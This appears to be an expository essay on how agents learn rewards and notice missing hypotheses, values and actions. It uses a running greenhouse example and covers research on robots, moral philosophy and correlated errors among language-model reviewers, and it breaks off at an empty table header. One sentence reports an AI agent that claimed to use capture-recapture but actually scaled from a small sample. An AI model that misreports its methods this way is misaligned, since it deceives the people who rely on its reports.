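P(choice) = exp(β × R(choice)) / Σ exp(β × R(c))

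R is the reward, and the sum runs over every option c. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0, the person chooses at random. If two options differ in reward by 1, the person picks the better one 73% of the time at β = 1 and 99% at β = 5.

Designers used to fix β in advance. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), which extends a 2018 conference paper, estimates it separately for each candidate reward. If one candidate is correct, the person's behaviour should look purposeful under it, and its β will be high. If the behaviour looks erratic under every candidate, each β will be low, which is a sign that the correct reward is missing. The candidates must be on the same scale, because doubling every reward and halving β leaves the probabilities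 unchanged.

Suppose the controller watches the gardener decide each evening whether to leave the lights on, and considers two candidate rewards. The growth reward is higher by 1 when she leaves them on, and the electricity reward is higher by 1 when she switches them off. For each candidate, let p be the share of evenings on which she picks the option with the higher reward. The best-fitting β is ln(p/(1 − p)) if p is at least one half, and 0 otherwise. If she left the lights on for 90 evenings out of 100, the β for growth would be 2.2.

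In fact, she switches the lights off whenever the neighbours are at home, and leaves them on for 55 evenings out of 100. A controller that fixed β at 1 would favour growth over electricity by about 22,000 to 1. A controller that estimated β would get 0.2 for growth and 0 for electricity, which suggests that neither explains her choices.

### Teaching a robot arm

Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a robot arm as it carried a coffee cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot could represent three features: efficient movement, closeness to the table and distance from the laptop.

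| What people tried to show | Known to the robot? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | High β for the right reward in 10 of 12 demonstrations |
| Keep the cup away from one's body | No | Low β for every candidate |
| The same, from another starting position | No | High β for "avoid the laptop" in some demonstrations |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | Unclear from one demonstration, correct after all 12 |

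The third row shows the most serious failure. Some of the paths that kept the cup away from the person's body also happened to avoid the laptop, so the robot was confident in the wrong explanation. Other people took paths close to the laptop, which lowered the robot's confidence. An agent can therefore catch this error only if it sees cases in which the known feature and the missing one lead to different behavior. Bobu and colleagues add that a robot with more candidate rewards will more often find one that fits by accident, and so needs more varied evidence.

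The last row is a partial false alarm. The robot's formula favoured lowering the cup to the table immediately, but people lowered it gradually, so they seemed to be poorly pursuing a goal already in the formula.

The robot can also estimate β from a push that corrects its path, by comparing the push with the gentlest one that would have had the same effect on the features it knows. For example, someone might push with 3 units of force downwards and 4 sideways, when the 3 downwards alone would have brought the cup just as close to the table. The estimated β is inversely proportional to the difference between the squares of the two total forces, here 25 − 9 = 16. With only 1 unit sideways, the difference would be 10 − 9 = 1 and β would be 16 times as high. A large unexplained sideways push suggests that the person wanted something else.

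In a further study with 12 people, a robot that learned less from corrections with a low β ended up closer to the intended behaviour when the corrections concerned a feature it lacked, and did no worse when it had the feature. Participants reported fewer unwanted changes but did not rate it significantly better at understanding what they wanted, which makes sense because it had only avoided learning the wrong thing. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot might stop and ask about a correction it cannot explain, or dismiss it and carry on. Dismissing the correction discards the robot's evidence of the missing value.

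### Errors in the model of how people choose

A low β can also mean that the agent models human choice wrongly. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that most methods assume people discount the future at a constant rate, but studies suggest that people often discount the near future more steeply.

Suppose the gardener values trays that arrive in t days at their number divided by 1 + t. Offered 10 trays today or 15 tomorrow, she compares 10 with 7.5 and takes the 10. Offered 10 trays in 30 days or 15 in 31, she compares 0.32 with 0.47 and waits for the 15. With a constant discount rate, she would either wait both times or take the 10 both times. A controller that assumes a constant rate might conclude that she chooses erratically, or that trays for today's market have some special value, even though its list of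 her values is complete.

The agent may also be wrong about which options a person had. Skalse and Abate cite work by Rachel Freedman and colleagues, who found that such mistakes can be catastrophic. For example, the gardener may leave the lights at full strength because she doesn't know about the dimmer switch. If the controller assumes she knows about it, it will take her choice as evidence that she doesn't care about the neighbours.

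Even a correct model of choice leaves the reward ambiguous. If the gardener waters rather than heats 90% of the time, the formula determines only that β times the difference in reward is 2.2. The difference could be 2.2 with a β of 1, or 1.1 with a β of 2. These two rewards would lead the controller to the same action, but other ambiguities matter more. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann studied agents that use the same behaviour to learn both a person's reward and how that person makes choices. A preference for simple explanations does not help, because some very simple ones are useless. One is that the person always gets exactly what they want, and another is that they want the opposite of what they get and always fail.

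Skalse and Abate derive exact conditions for how far real behaviour can depart from each of the standard models before the inferred reward becomes inaccurate. In a related conference paper from the same year, they conclude that very mild errors in the model can cause very large errors in the reward. A high β under one candidate is therefore not enough to show that the agent has found what people want.

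### Features that people neglect to show

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) considers people who care about a feature but fail to show it in their demonstrations. It assigns each feature i a value βᵢ for how much attention the person gave it and a weight θᵢ for how much it matters to them. Only the product βᵢ × θᵢ affects the person's behaviour, so a product near zero could mean that they don't care about the feature or that they were concentrating on something else. The robot can't tell which from similar demonstrations, however many it sees.

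The robot looks for features that vary widely from one demonstration to the next, such as the distance from a laptop. It then tells the person it is unsure about that feature and asks for new demonstrations. In a study with 12 people, these demonstrations improved the robot's choices by about 2% of the range from the worst available movement to the best. Demonstrations given without this explanation made its choices slightly worse, even if people had first watched the robot perform the task.

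*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) replaces the new demonstrations with choices between two movements. The robot discards its earlier estimates for the neglected features and asks about those features first. In simulation, this improved the reward of its chosen movements by an average of 13% over the standard method after five questions. Telling people which feature to consider also helped, but questions about one feature gave no information on how to balance it against the others. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature.

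Both methods start from a list of candidate features, so they handle ordinary uncertainty about the items on the list. In one example, a robot carries a knife through a kitchen and knows about a stove and a cat. It can ask whether to stay farther from the cat only because "distance to cat" is on its list.

A list that was adequate for the demonstrations can also prove inadequate later. *GIFT* (2026) warns that if the demonstrations cover only some situations, a robot may learn a reward that explains every demonstration but still misses what the person intended.

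### Neighbours who never complain

Suppose the gardener goes home at five and has never seen the greenhouse at night. She leaves the lights on 95 evenings out of 100. The fitted β for growth is 2.9, and the test detects no problem. The controller has correctly inferred her aim, but neither of them has considered how the lights affect the neighbours.

The neighbours could supply the missing evidence by complaining. If they don't, their silence is informative only to the extent that disturbed neighbours would have complained. Let c be the probability that they complain in a given month if the lights disturb them, and suppose that they never complain otherwise. Then n silent months multiply the odds that the lights disturb them by

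(1 − c)ⁿ

A year without complaints reduces the odds to 28% of what they were if c is 10%, and to 89% if c is 1%. If the neighbours don't know whom to write to, c is zero and the odds don't change. A controller that does not represent the neighbours cannot do this calculation, because it has no odds to update.

Animals, infants and people not yet born cannot complain to an agent's owner. Other people can complain but lack the words for what was done to them. The philosopher Miranda Fricker discusses the case of Carmita Wood, who left her job at Cornell University in the 1970s after repeated advances from a professor. When she applied for unemployment benefits, she could give only "personal" reasons, and her claim failed. Activists who took up her case coined the term "sexual harassment" in 1975. Before then, a record of complaints would have contained little trace of sexual harassment, though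 it was serious and common.

### When an agent's own ultimate values are incomplete

So far, something outside the agent has determined what its objective should include. An agent cares about an ultimate value for its own sake, so there is no further goal to compare that value with. Suppose the greenhouse's owner cares only about her family, her customers and her plants. Like the controller that could predict the neighbours' letter of complaint, she could foresee every one of their sleepless nights and give it no weight.

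Steele and Stefánsson hold that an agent's awareness can be understood only in relation to the ends it pursues. If this is right, an agent that lacks an end can also fail to notice other gaps in its awareness. The owner, for example, has no reason to find out how far the light travels, since nothing she cares about depends on it.

Evidence that an agent's objective lacks an ultimate value is less direct than a failed prediction. Conflicts among the agent's own judgements, new experiences, or the history of other people's mistakes may provide it.

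### Conflicts among one's own judgements

The philosopher John Rawls used the term "reflective equilibrium" for the state a person reaches by comparing judgements about particular cases with general principles and revising either until they agree. A conflict between a judgement and a principle can expose a consideration the person had missed.

Someone who believes that only the number of deaths matters would have to judge two cases alike, because each is a choice between one death and five. In the first, a runaway tram will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it to a track where it will kill one. In the second, a surgeon could save five patients by killing a healthy visitor and using his organs. Most people approve of diverting the tram but condemn the surgeon. Philosophers such as Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson used cases like these to look for other considerations, such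 as whether a death is the means of saving the others.

This has the same structure as the scores of 10 and 4. The two cases match on every feature the person counts, but the person judges them differently, so no principle based on those features alone can fit both verdicts. As with the scores, the person could instead treat one verdict as an error. Peter Singer has argued that some of these reactions come from an evolved aversion to close physical violence and deserve no weight. We can't tell from the conflict alone whether he is right.

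An agent can look for such conflicts on its own by imagining that different people are affected. If the owner would object to a neighbour's floodlight shining into her bedroom but sees nothing wrong with her own lights, she has to find a relevant difference between the two cases or change one of her judgements. This helps only if she thinks to make the comparison and is willing to judge both honestly.

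A set of values can also be consistent and still leave something out. Someone who never gives any weight to animals will find no conflict in their judgements about them. The philosopher Richard Brandt similarly objected to reflective equilibrium that making beliefs coherent does not make them credible if they were not credible to begin with. Defenders reply that people should also compare their judgements with theories from outside ethics, such as biological theories of pain. This gives a hidden prejudice more chances to conflict with something, but does not guarantee that it will.

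### New experiences

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences teach people things they could not have learned otherwise, and also change what they care about. Her main example is having a first child. She says a person cannot know what being a parent will be like for them before the child is born, so they can't assign it a value and choose by expected value in the usual way. She suggests they can instead decide whether they want to discover who they will become.

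Critics reply that prospective parents can ask other parents and use their answers to estimate probabilities. This may give them a good estimate of how satisfied they would be. It is less clear that they would learn about a new value this way, since a parent's report that "nothing else matters as much" may mean little to someone who has never felt it.

Experience is also ambiguous evidence of what matters. If the owner spends a month awake beside a floodlit factory and afterwards cares about her neighbours' sleep, she may have noticed something that already mattered. But people can also come to value things through addiction, flattery or pressure, and they may feel just as sure that those things matter. Paul imagines being invited to become a vampire when everyone who has become one recommends it. They might recommend it only because becoming a vampire made them approve of being one.

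An artificial agent faces the same difficulty if its designers retrain it. The new version may endorse a value that the old one lacked, but that does not show whether training revealed the value or merely installed it. Stored judgements from the old version can help, because someone can check whether the new value resolves conflicts among them.

### The record of moral change

The philosopher Evan Williams argues in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015) that our society is probably guilty of some serious wrong it has not recognised. One of his arguments is that most past societies did things that now seem terrible, such as keeping slaves, and many people who took part thought they were behaving well. It would be surprising if ours were the first to avoid such mistakes.

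He also argues that a society can go wrong in many ways. It can be mistaken about whose interests count, what harms them, or which duties come first. Suppose there are 20 such questions and we are 95% sure of our answer to each. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 answers are right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Real errors probably often occur together, which would raise this figure, but it could not exceed 95%.

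The historical argument relies on people judging past values by their present ones. If values merely drifted, every generation would still look back and see mistakes. Stanford's argument from the history of science shares this weakness only in part, because scientists can test an old theory by its predictions. The record is stronger evidence of error where people relied on a factual claim that proved false or broke their own principles, and defenders of slavery often did both.

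The record is also better evidence of moral error than of moral unawareness. Enslaved people knew that slavery harmed them, and many said so. Slaveholders heard this objection and dismissed it, so they did not lack the concept. Sexual harassment is closer to a case of a missing concept, because even the people it harmed once had no shared name for it. A count of past moral errors would therefore overstate how often people lacked a moral concept.

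Williams does not claim to know which wrong we are committing. He recommends investing in research that might identify it and keeping institutions flexible enough to change quickly if it does.

### Whether there is anything to discover

Philosophers disagree about what it would mean for an ultimate value to be missing. Moral realists hold that some things matter regardless of what anyone thinks of them. Anti-realists deny this, but some still allow that a value could be missing.

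| View | What a missing value would be | Whether the agent could discover one |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | Something that matters whatever the agent or anyone else thinks | Possibly, but even perfect reflection might miss it |
| Value depends on ideal reflection | Something the agent would care about if it knew all the facts and thought clearly | Yes, by learning about itself |
| Value depends on present attitudes | Nothing, since only what the agent already cares about has value for it | No, although its attitudes may change |
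| Error theory | Nothing, because all claims that something has moral value are false | No |

The second view is common among anti-realists, although some of its defenders call themselves realists. On this view, different agents can be missing different values. The owner has overlooked a value if she would come to care about the neighbours after full reflection, but another owner who would remain indifferent has not. A realist can say that the indifferent owner has made a mistake.

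Realists and anti-realists also interpret the evidence differently. If people from many backgrounds come to condemn slavery, a realist may take this as a sign that they have found a moral truth, while an anti-realist can explain it by shared needs and feelings. Both explanations predict agreement, so neither is easy to test. However, realists and believers in ideal reflection have similar reasons to look for conflicts and seek out unfamiliar experiences. People who think that value depends only on present attitudes have less reason to do so, unless they already want to reconsider those attitudes.

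The dispute matters less for a controller that is meant to serve people. If its owner wants it to respect the neighbours but its objective leaves them out, the objective is incomplete on any of these views.

### Moral uncertainty and moral unawareness

An agent can also be unsure which moral theory is right. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), Will MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord argue that if the values different theories assign to an action can be compared, the agent should calculate expected value as usual, with moral theories in place of hypotheses about the world.

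Suppose the owner is deciding whether to use slug pellets that would save ten trays but poison hedgehogs. She gives a probability of 70% to a theory on which only people matter, and 30% to one on which animals matter too. Using the pellets has a value of 10 on the first theory and −30 on the second, compared with 0 for not using them. The expected value of using them is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−30) = −2, so she doesn't use them. This is ordinary uncertainty, because she has stated both theories and given each a probability. However, the calculation needs a common scale for the two theories, and philosophers disagree about whether one exists.

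Moral unawareness is a different problem, because no adjustment of the 70% and 30% will give weight to a consideration that has no place in either theory. A hint that the lights disturb the neighbours helps to show which problem an owner has. An owner who already believes that everyone's interests count, but has never thought about where the light goes, will immediately give weight to the neighbours' sleep. She lacked a fact, but her ultimate values already covered the neighbours. Another owner may have considered the idea that strangers matter and given it a probability of 20%, so she is morally uncertain. A third may have only ever thought about what she owes to people she deals with. She can understand that the lights wake the neighbours and still not see why this bears on her decision, until someone suggests that strangers' interests might count.

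The third owner could reserve 10% probability for a moral theory she has never thought of. In the slug-pellet case, this would reduce the probabilities of the two known theories to 63% and 27%. The expected value of using the pellets would then be −1.8 + 0.1 × x, where x is the value the unknown theory gives them. She should use them if x is above 18, but she can't work out x from the probability she reserved. A catch-all hypothesis about failed trays has the same problem, except that more trays may eventually suggest what the hypothesis was missing.

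The reserve may still give her a reason to prefer choices she can undo. If she postpones using the pellets, she can still use them next year, whereas she cannot bring back a poisoned hedgehog. But postponing can also do permanent harm, and the loss that matters most under an unknown theory might be one she has not noticed.

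## Choosing an outside check

An outside check works because its source has different concepts, data or aims from the agent's. For example, a neighbour who lies awake at night could tell the greenhouse owner about a loss the owner has not noticed, even if the neighbour knows nothing about seedlings or moral philosophy. Greater intelligence alone is not enough, because a faster copy of the controller with the same hypotheses and tray counts would reach the same wrong conclusion.

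Different sources suit different gaps:

| Source | What it can add | Gaps it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A teacher, such as the gardener | New concepts and actions | Unconceived hypotheses, unconsidered actions | Cannot teach what she doesn't know |
| Another agent that has acted differently | Data the agent never collected | Misspecification that the agent's own behaviour hides | May share the agent's blind spots |
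| The people whose values are at stake | What matters to them | Unrecognized values | May be unable to say it, or have nobody to tell |
| A varied population filtered by results | Outcomes nobody predicted | Gaps that nobody can name | Learns by losing some of its members |

Another agent can be a useful check if it has behaved differently, even if its model is no better. For example, a controller that sprays a useless tonic almost every day would need decades to learn from the rare omissions that the tonic does nothing. A second controller that has never sprayed already has plenty of days without the tonic in its log.

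### A teacher who speaks up

Innes and Lascarides's learning agent asks for another variable when its rewards contradict each other, but the expert can also volunteer advice. The expert mostly leaves the agent to learn by itself. It speaks only if more than 10 steps have passed since its last advice, a better action than the one the agent took was available at the latest step, and the agent is doing badly. The agent counts as doing badly if its recent results fall short of the best possible by more than a set tolerance, or if its current attempt has run for more than 50 steps.

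In the greenhouse, the advice might be that opening the vent last month would have been better than heating. If the vent isn't already on the controller's list of actions, the controller adds it.

The words "last month" are deliberately ambiguous, which keeps the phrase short and true. The gardener uses them to mean the whole month, including the fungus in the soil, while the controller takes them to mean only what it can describe, such as "a month when many trays failed". A full description could involve dozens of features the controller is unaware of. A description in the controller's own terms, such as "when many trays fail, open the vent", might be false, because venting may do harm when the cause is dry soil.

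The controller concludes from this advice that venting beats heating in at least one situation with many failed trays. That will stay true whatever it learns later. It also assumes that venting beats heating whenever many trays fail, and acts on this assumption until other advice conflicts with it.

Suppose many trays fail again in July, and this time the gardener says that heating would have been better than venting. Both pieces of advice are true, but the controller's working assumptions contradict each other. Since the gardener never makes mistakes, the controller can infer from this misunderstanding that the two months differ in some feature it cannot represent. It asks what the difference was, and the gardener can answer "fungus". She only has to name one difference, even if there are several.

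*Learning Structured Decision Problems with Unawareness* (Innes and Lascarides, 2019) applies the same approach to one-step decisions. There the expert recommends whichever better action introduces the fewest new ones. If the expert has told the agent that a feature matters but the agent finds nothing that the feature influences, the agent can also ask what the feature affects directly.

In a farming example, Innes and Lascarides start the learner with a few factors, such as rain, grain, fertiliser and yield. The full problem also includes fungus and fungicide, insects and pesticide, and local concern and bad press, so a single teacher may have to supply hypotheses, actions and values.

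### Keeping what the learner already knew

When the agent discovers an action, it starts a new model for that action and doesn't change the others. A new feature is harder to handle because the old records do not contain it. For example, the controller can't go back and count the months with fungus.

The method throws away the old counts but turns the conclusions drawn from them into starting beliefs for the larger model. Suppose the controller gives 70% to the hypothesis that watering affects failures and 30% to the hypothesis that it doesn't. On learning about fungus, it moves a tenth of each probability to a version in which fungus matters too:

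| | Fungus has no effect | Fungus has an effect |
|---|---|---|
| Watering has an effect | 63% | 7% |
| Watering has no effect | 27% | 3% |

The ratio stays at seven to three in both columns. Like reverse Bayesianism, this preserves a mistake if the old evidence looks different once the agent knows about fungus. The method limits the damage by counting the agent's old estimates of how often each outcome occurs as only a few observations, so new data soon outweigh them. Innes and Lascarides discard the records because recalculating from them would take a lot of computation. A greenhouse controller with a few years of monthly data would have little to recalculate, so it could keep them.

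### What the experiments found

In one test, a robot had to buy coffee and bring it to its owner, and got wet if it went out in the rain without an umbrella. The problem had six yes-or-no features and four actions, but at the start the robot knew only how to move and whether its owner had coffee. In 50 runs of 1,000 steps each, it learned the best behaviour with the expert's help. A version that erased its estimates after every discovery also learned it, but took longer.

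A more tolerant expert never mentioned the umbrella, because staying dry added so little to the reward that the robot's behaviour was already good enough without it.

The larger factory problem has 14 features and 14 actions, and the agent started out knowing one feature and four actions. As before, over 20 runs of 10,000 steps, it reached the best behaviour, and did so sooner when it kept its estimates. The expert's tolerance made more difference here, presumably because there was more to discover.

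In the one-step problems, which had up to 36 variables, the agent began with one action variable and one outcome. In results averaged over 100 runs, it learned the best policy over 5,000 trials. With an expert ten times as tolerant, it learned more slowly and ended with a worse policy, because the expert never revealed the last few useful actions. This fits the theorems in both papers, which guarantee only that the agent's shortfall eventually drops to the expert's tolerance or below. So an agent should not treat an expert's silence as a sign that its list of actions is complete.

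### If the teacher can be wrong

Innes and Lascarides assume that the expert knows the whole problem, cooperates and never makes a mistake, but not that the expert knows what the agent believes. They suggest studying fallible experts in later work.

The guarantees fail in several ways if the expert is imperfect. A gardener who has never heard of the fungus cannot mention it. She also judges the controller against her own idea of the best policy, so she may stop advising it when there is a better policy that neither has found. A fungicide salesman might name only the actions that he profits from. The controller may also keep following bad advice against the evidence of its own data, and would stop only if it received conflicting advice.

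Contradictions are also weaker evidence when the teacher is fallible. Suppose the gardener is right 95% of the time about which of two actions was better. The controller gives a 10% probability to a missing feature that would reverse the better action in half of all pairs of months that look alike. If she gives opposite advice in two such months, an agent that trusts her completely will be certain that a feature is missing. A controller that uses Bayes' rule and allows for her errors will raise the probability only to 37%, because she may have made a mistake. A second such pair would raise it to about 75%. A controller with a fallible teacher should therefore wait for repeated contradictions, or ask her to reconsider her earlier advice, before it adds a feature.

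### Estimating what two reviewers both missed

Suppose two people separately review the controller's program and list what its model leaves out. One finds 20 gaps and the other finds 15, with 10 on both lists, so together they have found 25 different gaps.

Biologists estimate the size of an animal population from an overlap like this, by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. The method is called capture-recapture. The second reviewer found 10 of the first reviewer's 20 gaps, or half. If that reviewer finds half of all gaps, the 15 findings imply a total of 30:

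Total = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30

About 5 gaps therefore remain unseen. This estimate compares two sources, unlike the Good-Turing estimate, which uses faults that appear only once in a log. It is rough because the numbers are so small, and anything from one to eight remaining gaps would be unsurprising.

The calculation assumes that the reviewers search independently, so that one reviewer finding a gap doesn't make the other more likely to find it. Suppose there are 30 gaps, but both reviewers trained at the same college and look in the same places. One finds 20 gaps, the other finds 15, and 14 of these are on both lists. The estimate is then 20 × 15 / 14, or about 21.4. Together they have found 21 different gaps, so almost none seem to remain, when 9 do. Looking in the same places reduced the number of gaps they found and also made the estimate too low to show how many they missed.

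Reviewers with nothing in common can make the same error if some gaps are harder to see than others. Suppose that 15 of the 30 gaps are obvious and each reviewer finds 90% of them, while the other 15 are obscure and each reviewer finds 10%. Each will find about 15 gaps, about 12 of which the other will also find. The estimated total is about 18, which again leaves almost nothing to find, although 12 gaps remain. In the extreme case, neither reviewer has the concept needed to recognise a gap, so the calculation omits it. The estimate will instead be too high if the reviewers divide the work, so that one inspects the water lines and the other talks to the neighbours, because they will share too few findings.

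Low overlap is therefore a good reason to keep looking, whereas high overlap is reassuring only if the reviewers had different backgrounds and methods. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) compares ways to select research papers for a review, using nine sets of selections that cover 316 relevant records. Seven of these records appear in only one set, and people made the selection each time. The comparison cannot count the relevant records that everyone missed, because the researchers confirmed relevance only for records that somebody had put forward.

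An agent may report a capture-recapture estimate without having calculated one. *Apodex Discovery* (2026) describes an AI agent that was instructed to use capture-recapture to estimate how many different documents several sources held. The agent named that method but scaled up from a small sample instead.

### When the reviewers are language models

Language models often make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of asking several of them to review an agent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more on their errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models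 Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed questions on that subject chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

If n reviewers' errors have an average correlation of ρ, their average error rate is about as reliable as that of this many independent reviewers:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) applies this formula to models that judge which of two answers is better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three count as 1.4 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that number above 1/0.56, or about 1.8.

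Results are similar on other tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1–0.3 among people. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) finds a correlation of 0.59 between different smaller models on rough numerical estimates, so 30 estimates are equivalent to only 1.65 independent ones.

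Some pairs of models are much less alike. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared models on 62 tasks and found a correlation of only 0.12 between the deviations of Claude and Gemini, while a cluster of other models averaged 0.90. These studies measure different things, so their figures are not directly comparable. A designer would do better to measure the correlation on the intended task than to assume that different companies' models are independent.

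The most accurate models do not always make the best panel. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that they do when errors are independent, but gives an example in which a more varied panel of weaker models succeeds where a panel of stronger ones fails. Hossain and colleagues found that adding five weaker models to six strong ones raised the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. However, the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less often than the majority of three strong models from different companies (93.3%).

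A majority vote is also the wrong way to find gaps, because the gardener needs only one reviewer to mention the fungus. On the Colombian law questions, 15 models voting together scored 84.3% and the best single model scored 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. A vote would discard many suggestions that only one reviewer made. The gardener should instead collect every suggestion and find a way to test each one, for example by examining the soil.

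The whole panel will miss some gaps, and comparing the reviewers in pairs cannot show how many. Suppose three models each fail 20 of 40 questions, and each pair has 10 failures in common. All three might fail the same 10 questions, or they might have no failures common to all three. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems and found 17 that every model got wrong, compared with about 8 predicted from the correlations between pairs.

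However, answers with similar wording may still contain different ideas. Earlier research described an "Artificial Hivemind" of models that give much the same answers to open-ended questions. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) finds that much of this similarity comes from answering the same prompt, although some remains after allowing for that, and that changing the prompt reliably makes answers more varied. A designer could therefore ask one model what might kill seedlings and another what an angry neighbour would write. This may elicit ideas the models had failed to consider, but it cannot supply a concept that every model lacks.

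### A population filtered by results

All these reviewers have to think of a gap before they can report it, whereas a varied population can cope with one that nobody has thought of. *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues, 2025) contrasts two ways of preparing for an unknown future. Machine-learning researchers usually collect problems, add others they can foresee, and train one agent on them all. Evolution keeps producing different organisms, and later events remove those that cannot cope.

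Zebra mussels travelled from Europe to the North American Great Lakes in ships' ballast tanks in the 1980s and spread rapidly in waters their ancestors had never encountered. By contrast, some self-driving cars have been confused by traffic lights lying in the back of a trailer.

Suppose the owner runs 20 greenhouses, each on a different plan, and each plan has a 5% chance of withstanding a disease that nobody has heard of. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one plan works is 64%. If all 20 greenhouses use the same plan, it is 5%. When a plan works, the owner can copy it without knowing what the disease was or why the plan worked.

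The comparison with evolution needs care. People notice the mussels that clog their water pipes more than the many species that arrive somewhere new and die out. Lehman and colleagues argue for a direction of research and do not claim that designers should imitate evolution in everything. A filter also improves only through losses, which may be acceptable when the losses are seedlings but not when a failure harms many people or cannot be reversed.

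This method is also poor at finding values. If the owner keeps the plans with the most healthy trays, she may choose the brightest night lights and disturb 20 streets instead of one. To prevent this, she must include the neighbours' sleep in the results she compares, so someone has to tell her about it first.

### An agent that knows more than its reviewers

Even if a controller knows more about plants, chemistry and ethics than any person, people can still tell it things it has not observed, such as whether they slept last night or what the mould in a corner without a sensor smells like. They can also make choices that did not exist until it asked, such as whether to accept brighter lights in exchange for free tomatoes. And they can often recognise a bad result without understanding the method that produced it.

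Simulating the neighbours is an inside check, so it does not replace asking them. It can help the controller recall what it already knows about them, but a simulated neighbour can object only to things that the controller's model of her includes. If the controller represents her only as someone who wants to sleep, the simulated neighbour may accept blackout curtains. The real neighbour may be an amateur astronomer who wants a dark sky.

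An agent's reviewers have gaps too. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges underrate models more accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a correct answer wrong if it would have answered differently. A person who has never heard of the fungus may also reject the right explanation for the failed trays. The agent should neither accept every objection nor ignore objections from anyone who knows less. It can separate what a reviewer has observed from the reviewer's explanation of it. The neighbour is a good source on whether she slept, but she may be wrong about which greenhouse kept her awake.

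Agreement with reviewers is least informative when they share the agent's errors. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that when outside sources are wrong equally often, the most harmful is the one whose mistakes match what the receiving model already tends to believe. An agent trained on people's writing may share gaps with every person it could ask. Before sexual harassment had a name, for example, an agent would not have found one in that writing or heard one from a reviewer. No choice of reviewer rules out such shared gaps, so agreement cannot show that the agent's model is complete.

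### Commitments that stay open to new awareness

An outside check is useful only if the agent can still change its plans. Some theorists think an agent should follow updatelessness, which means choosing a policy at the outset and keeping to it whatever the agent observes later. This can help an agent deal with others who predict its behaviour, but it may commit the agent to a policy it chose before it had thought of something important. In *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), Macé, Clifton and Kollin proposed a way round this problem. They worry that early artificial general intelligence might rush into commitments to gain an advantage over rivals.

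They illustrate it with a game of Chicken. Alice and another driver head towards each other, and each can swerve or keep going. The other driver perfectly predicts Alice's policy and chooses the best response. Alice has thought only of ordinary drivers, who swerve if they predict that she will always keep going. She has not thought of a reckless driver, who keeps going whatever she does. Her results are:

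| Alice's policy | Ordinary driver | Reckless driver |
|---|---|---|
| Always keep going | 0 | −10 |
| Swerve if the other driver keeps going | −1 | −1 |

Alice commits to never swerving. When the other driver doesn't swerve either, she thinks of reckless drivers for the first time. A closed-minded Alice sticks to her policy despite this discovery and crashes. An open-minded Alice asks what probability she should have given to a reckless driver at the start, had she thought of one, and follows the policy that would have been best given that probability. If the probability is p, never swerving is worth −10p and swerving is worth −1, so she swerves if p is above 10%.

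This differs from ordinary updating because Alice does not use the fact that this driver kept going. If she decides that p should have been 5%, her old policy was worth −0.5 on average. Judged from the start, that policy still looks good, so although she is open to new hypotheses, she sticks to it and keeps going even though she can now see that she will crash.

An opponent can also exploit her willingness to revise her policy. Suppose she would set p at 50%. An ordinary driver who foresees this can keep going on purpose, which makes her think of reckless drivers and swerve, so she gets −1 instead of 0. She could avoid this by refusing to revise her policy whenever a revision would let someone exploit her, but at a p of 50% refusing is worth −5 instead of −1. Macé and colleagues show that no rule can always both choose the best policy from the start and avoid this kind of exploitation. They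 prefer to choose the best policy, even if others can sometimes exploit it. A greenhouse controller with the same rule would need to consider why someone is telling it about a new possibility, since even a true hint may serve the informant's interests.

The proposal also needs a way to set p, which Macé and colleagues leave open. Treating both kinds of driver as equally likely gives 50%, but they call that example unrealistic. Reverse Bayesianism does not determine how much probability a new hypothesis should get. They also leave open whether agents should revise their values in this way. If the controller has committed to running the lights for a year, it might consider whether it would have done so had it thought of the neighbours. But if it is open to such revision, a persuasive outsider could also change its values.

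An open-minded agent can choose only among policies that fit what it has already done, so it cannot undo past actions, such as a night of bright lights. It might also have reasons to become closed-minded. A fixed policy may need less computation and be easier for others to predict, which makes it a stronger commitment. Agents racing to commit would therefore face pressure to give up the openness that the proposal is meant to protect.

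## Testing a language-model agent for each kind of gap

Reviewers cannot count the gaps they all miss, but a tester can create one by withholding part of a task that the agent normally does well. She then checks whether the agent mentions the omission without being prompted.

Suppose the owner replaces the greenhouse controller with a language-model agent. It reads her instructions, the equipment manual and the tray records, then types commands to run the equipment. Its training text covered plant diseases, ventilation and complaints about bright lights, so most of its gaps will probably be failures to recall what it learned.

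### What to withhold

| Kind of gap | What the tester withholds | Clue she leaves in | Sign that the agent has noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
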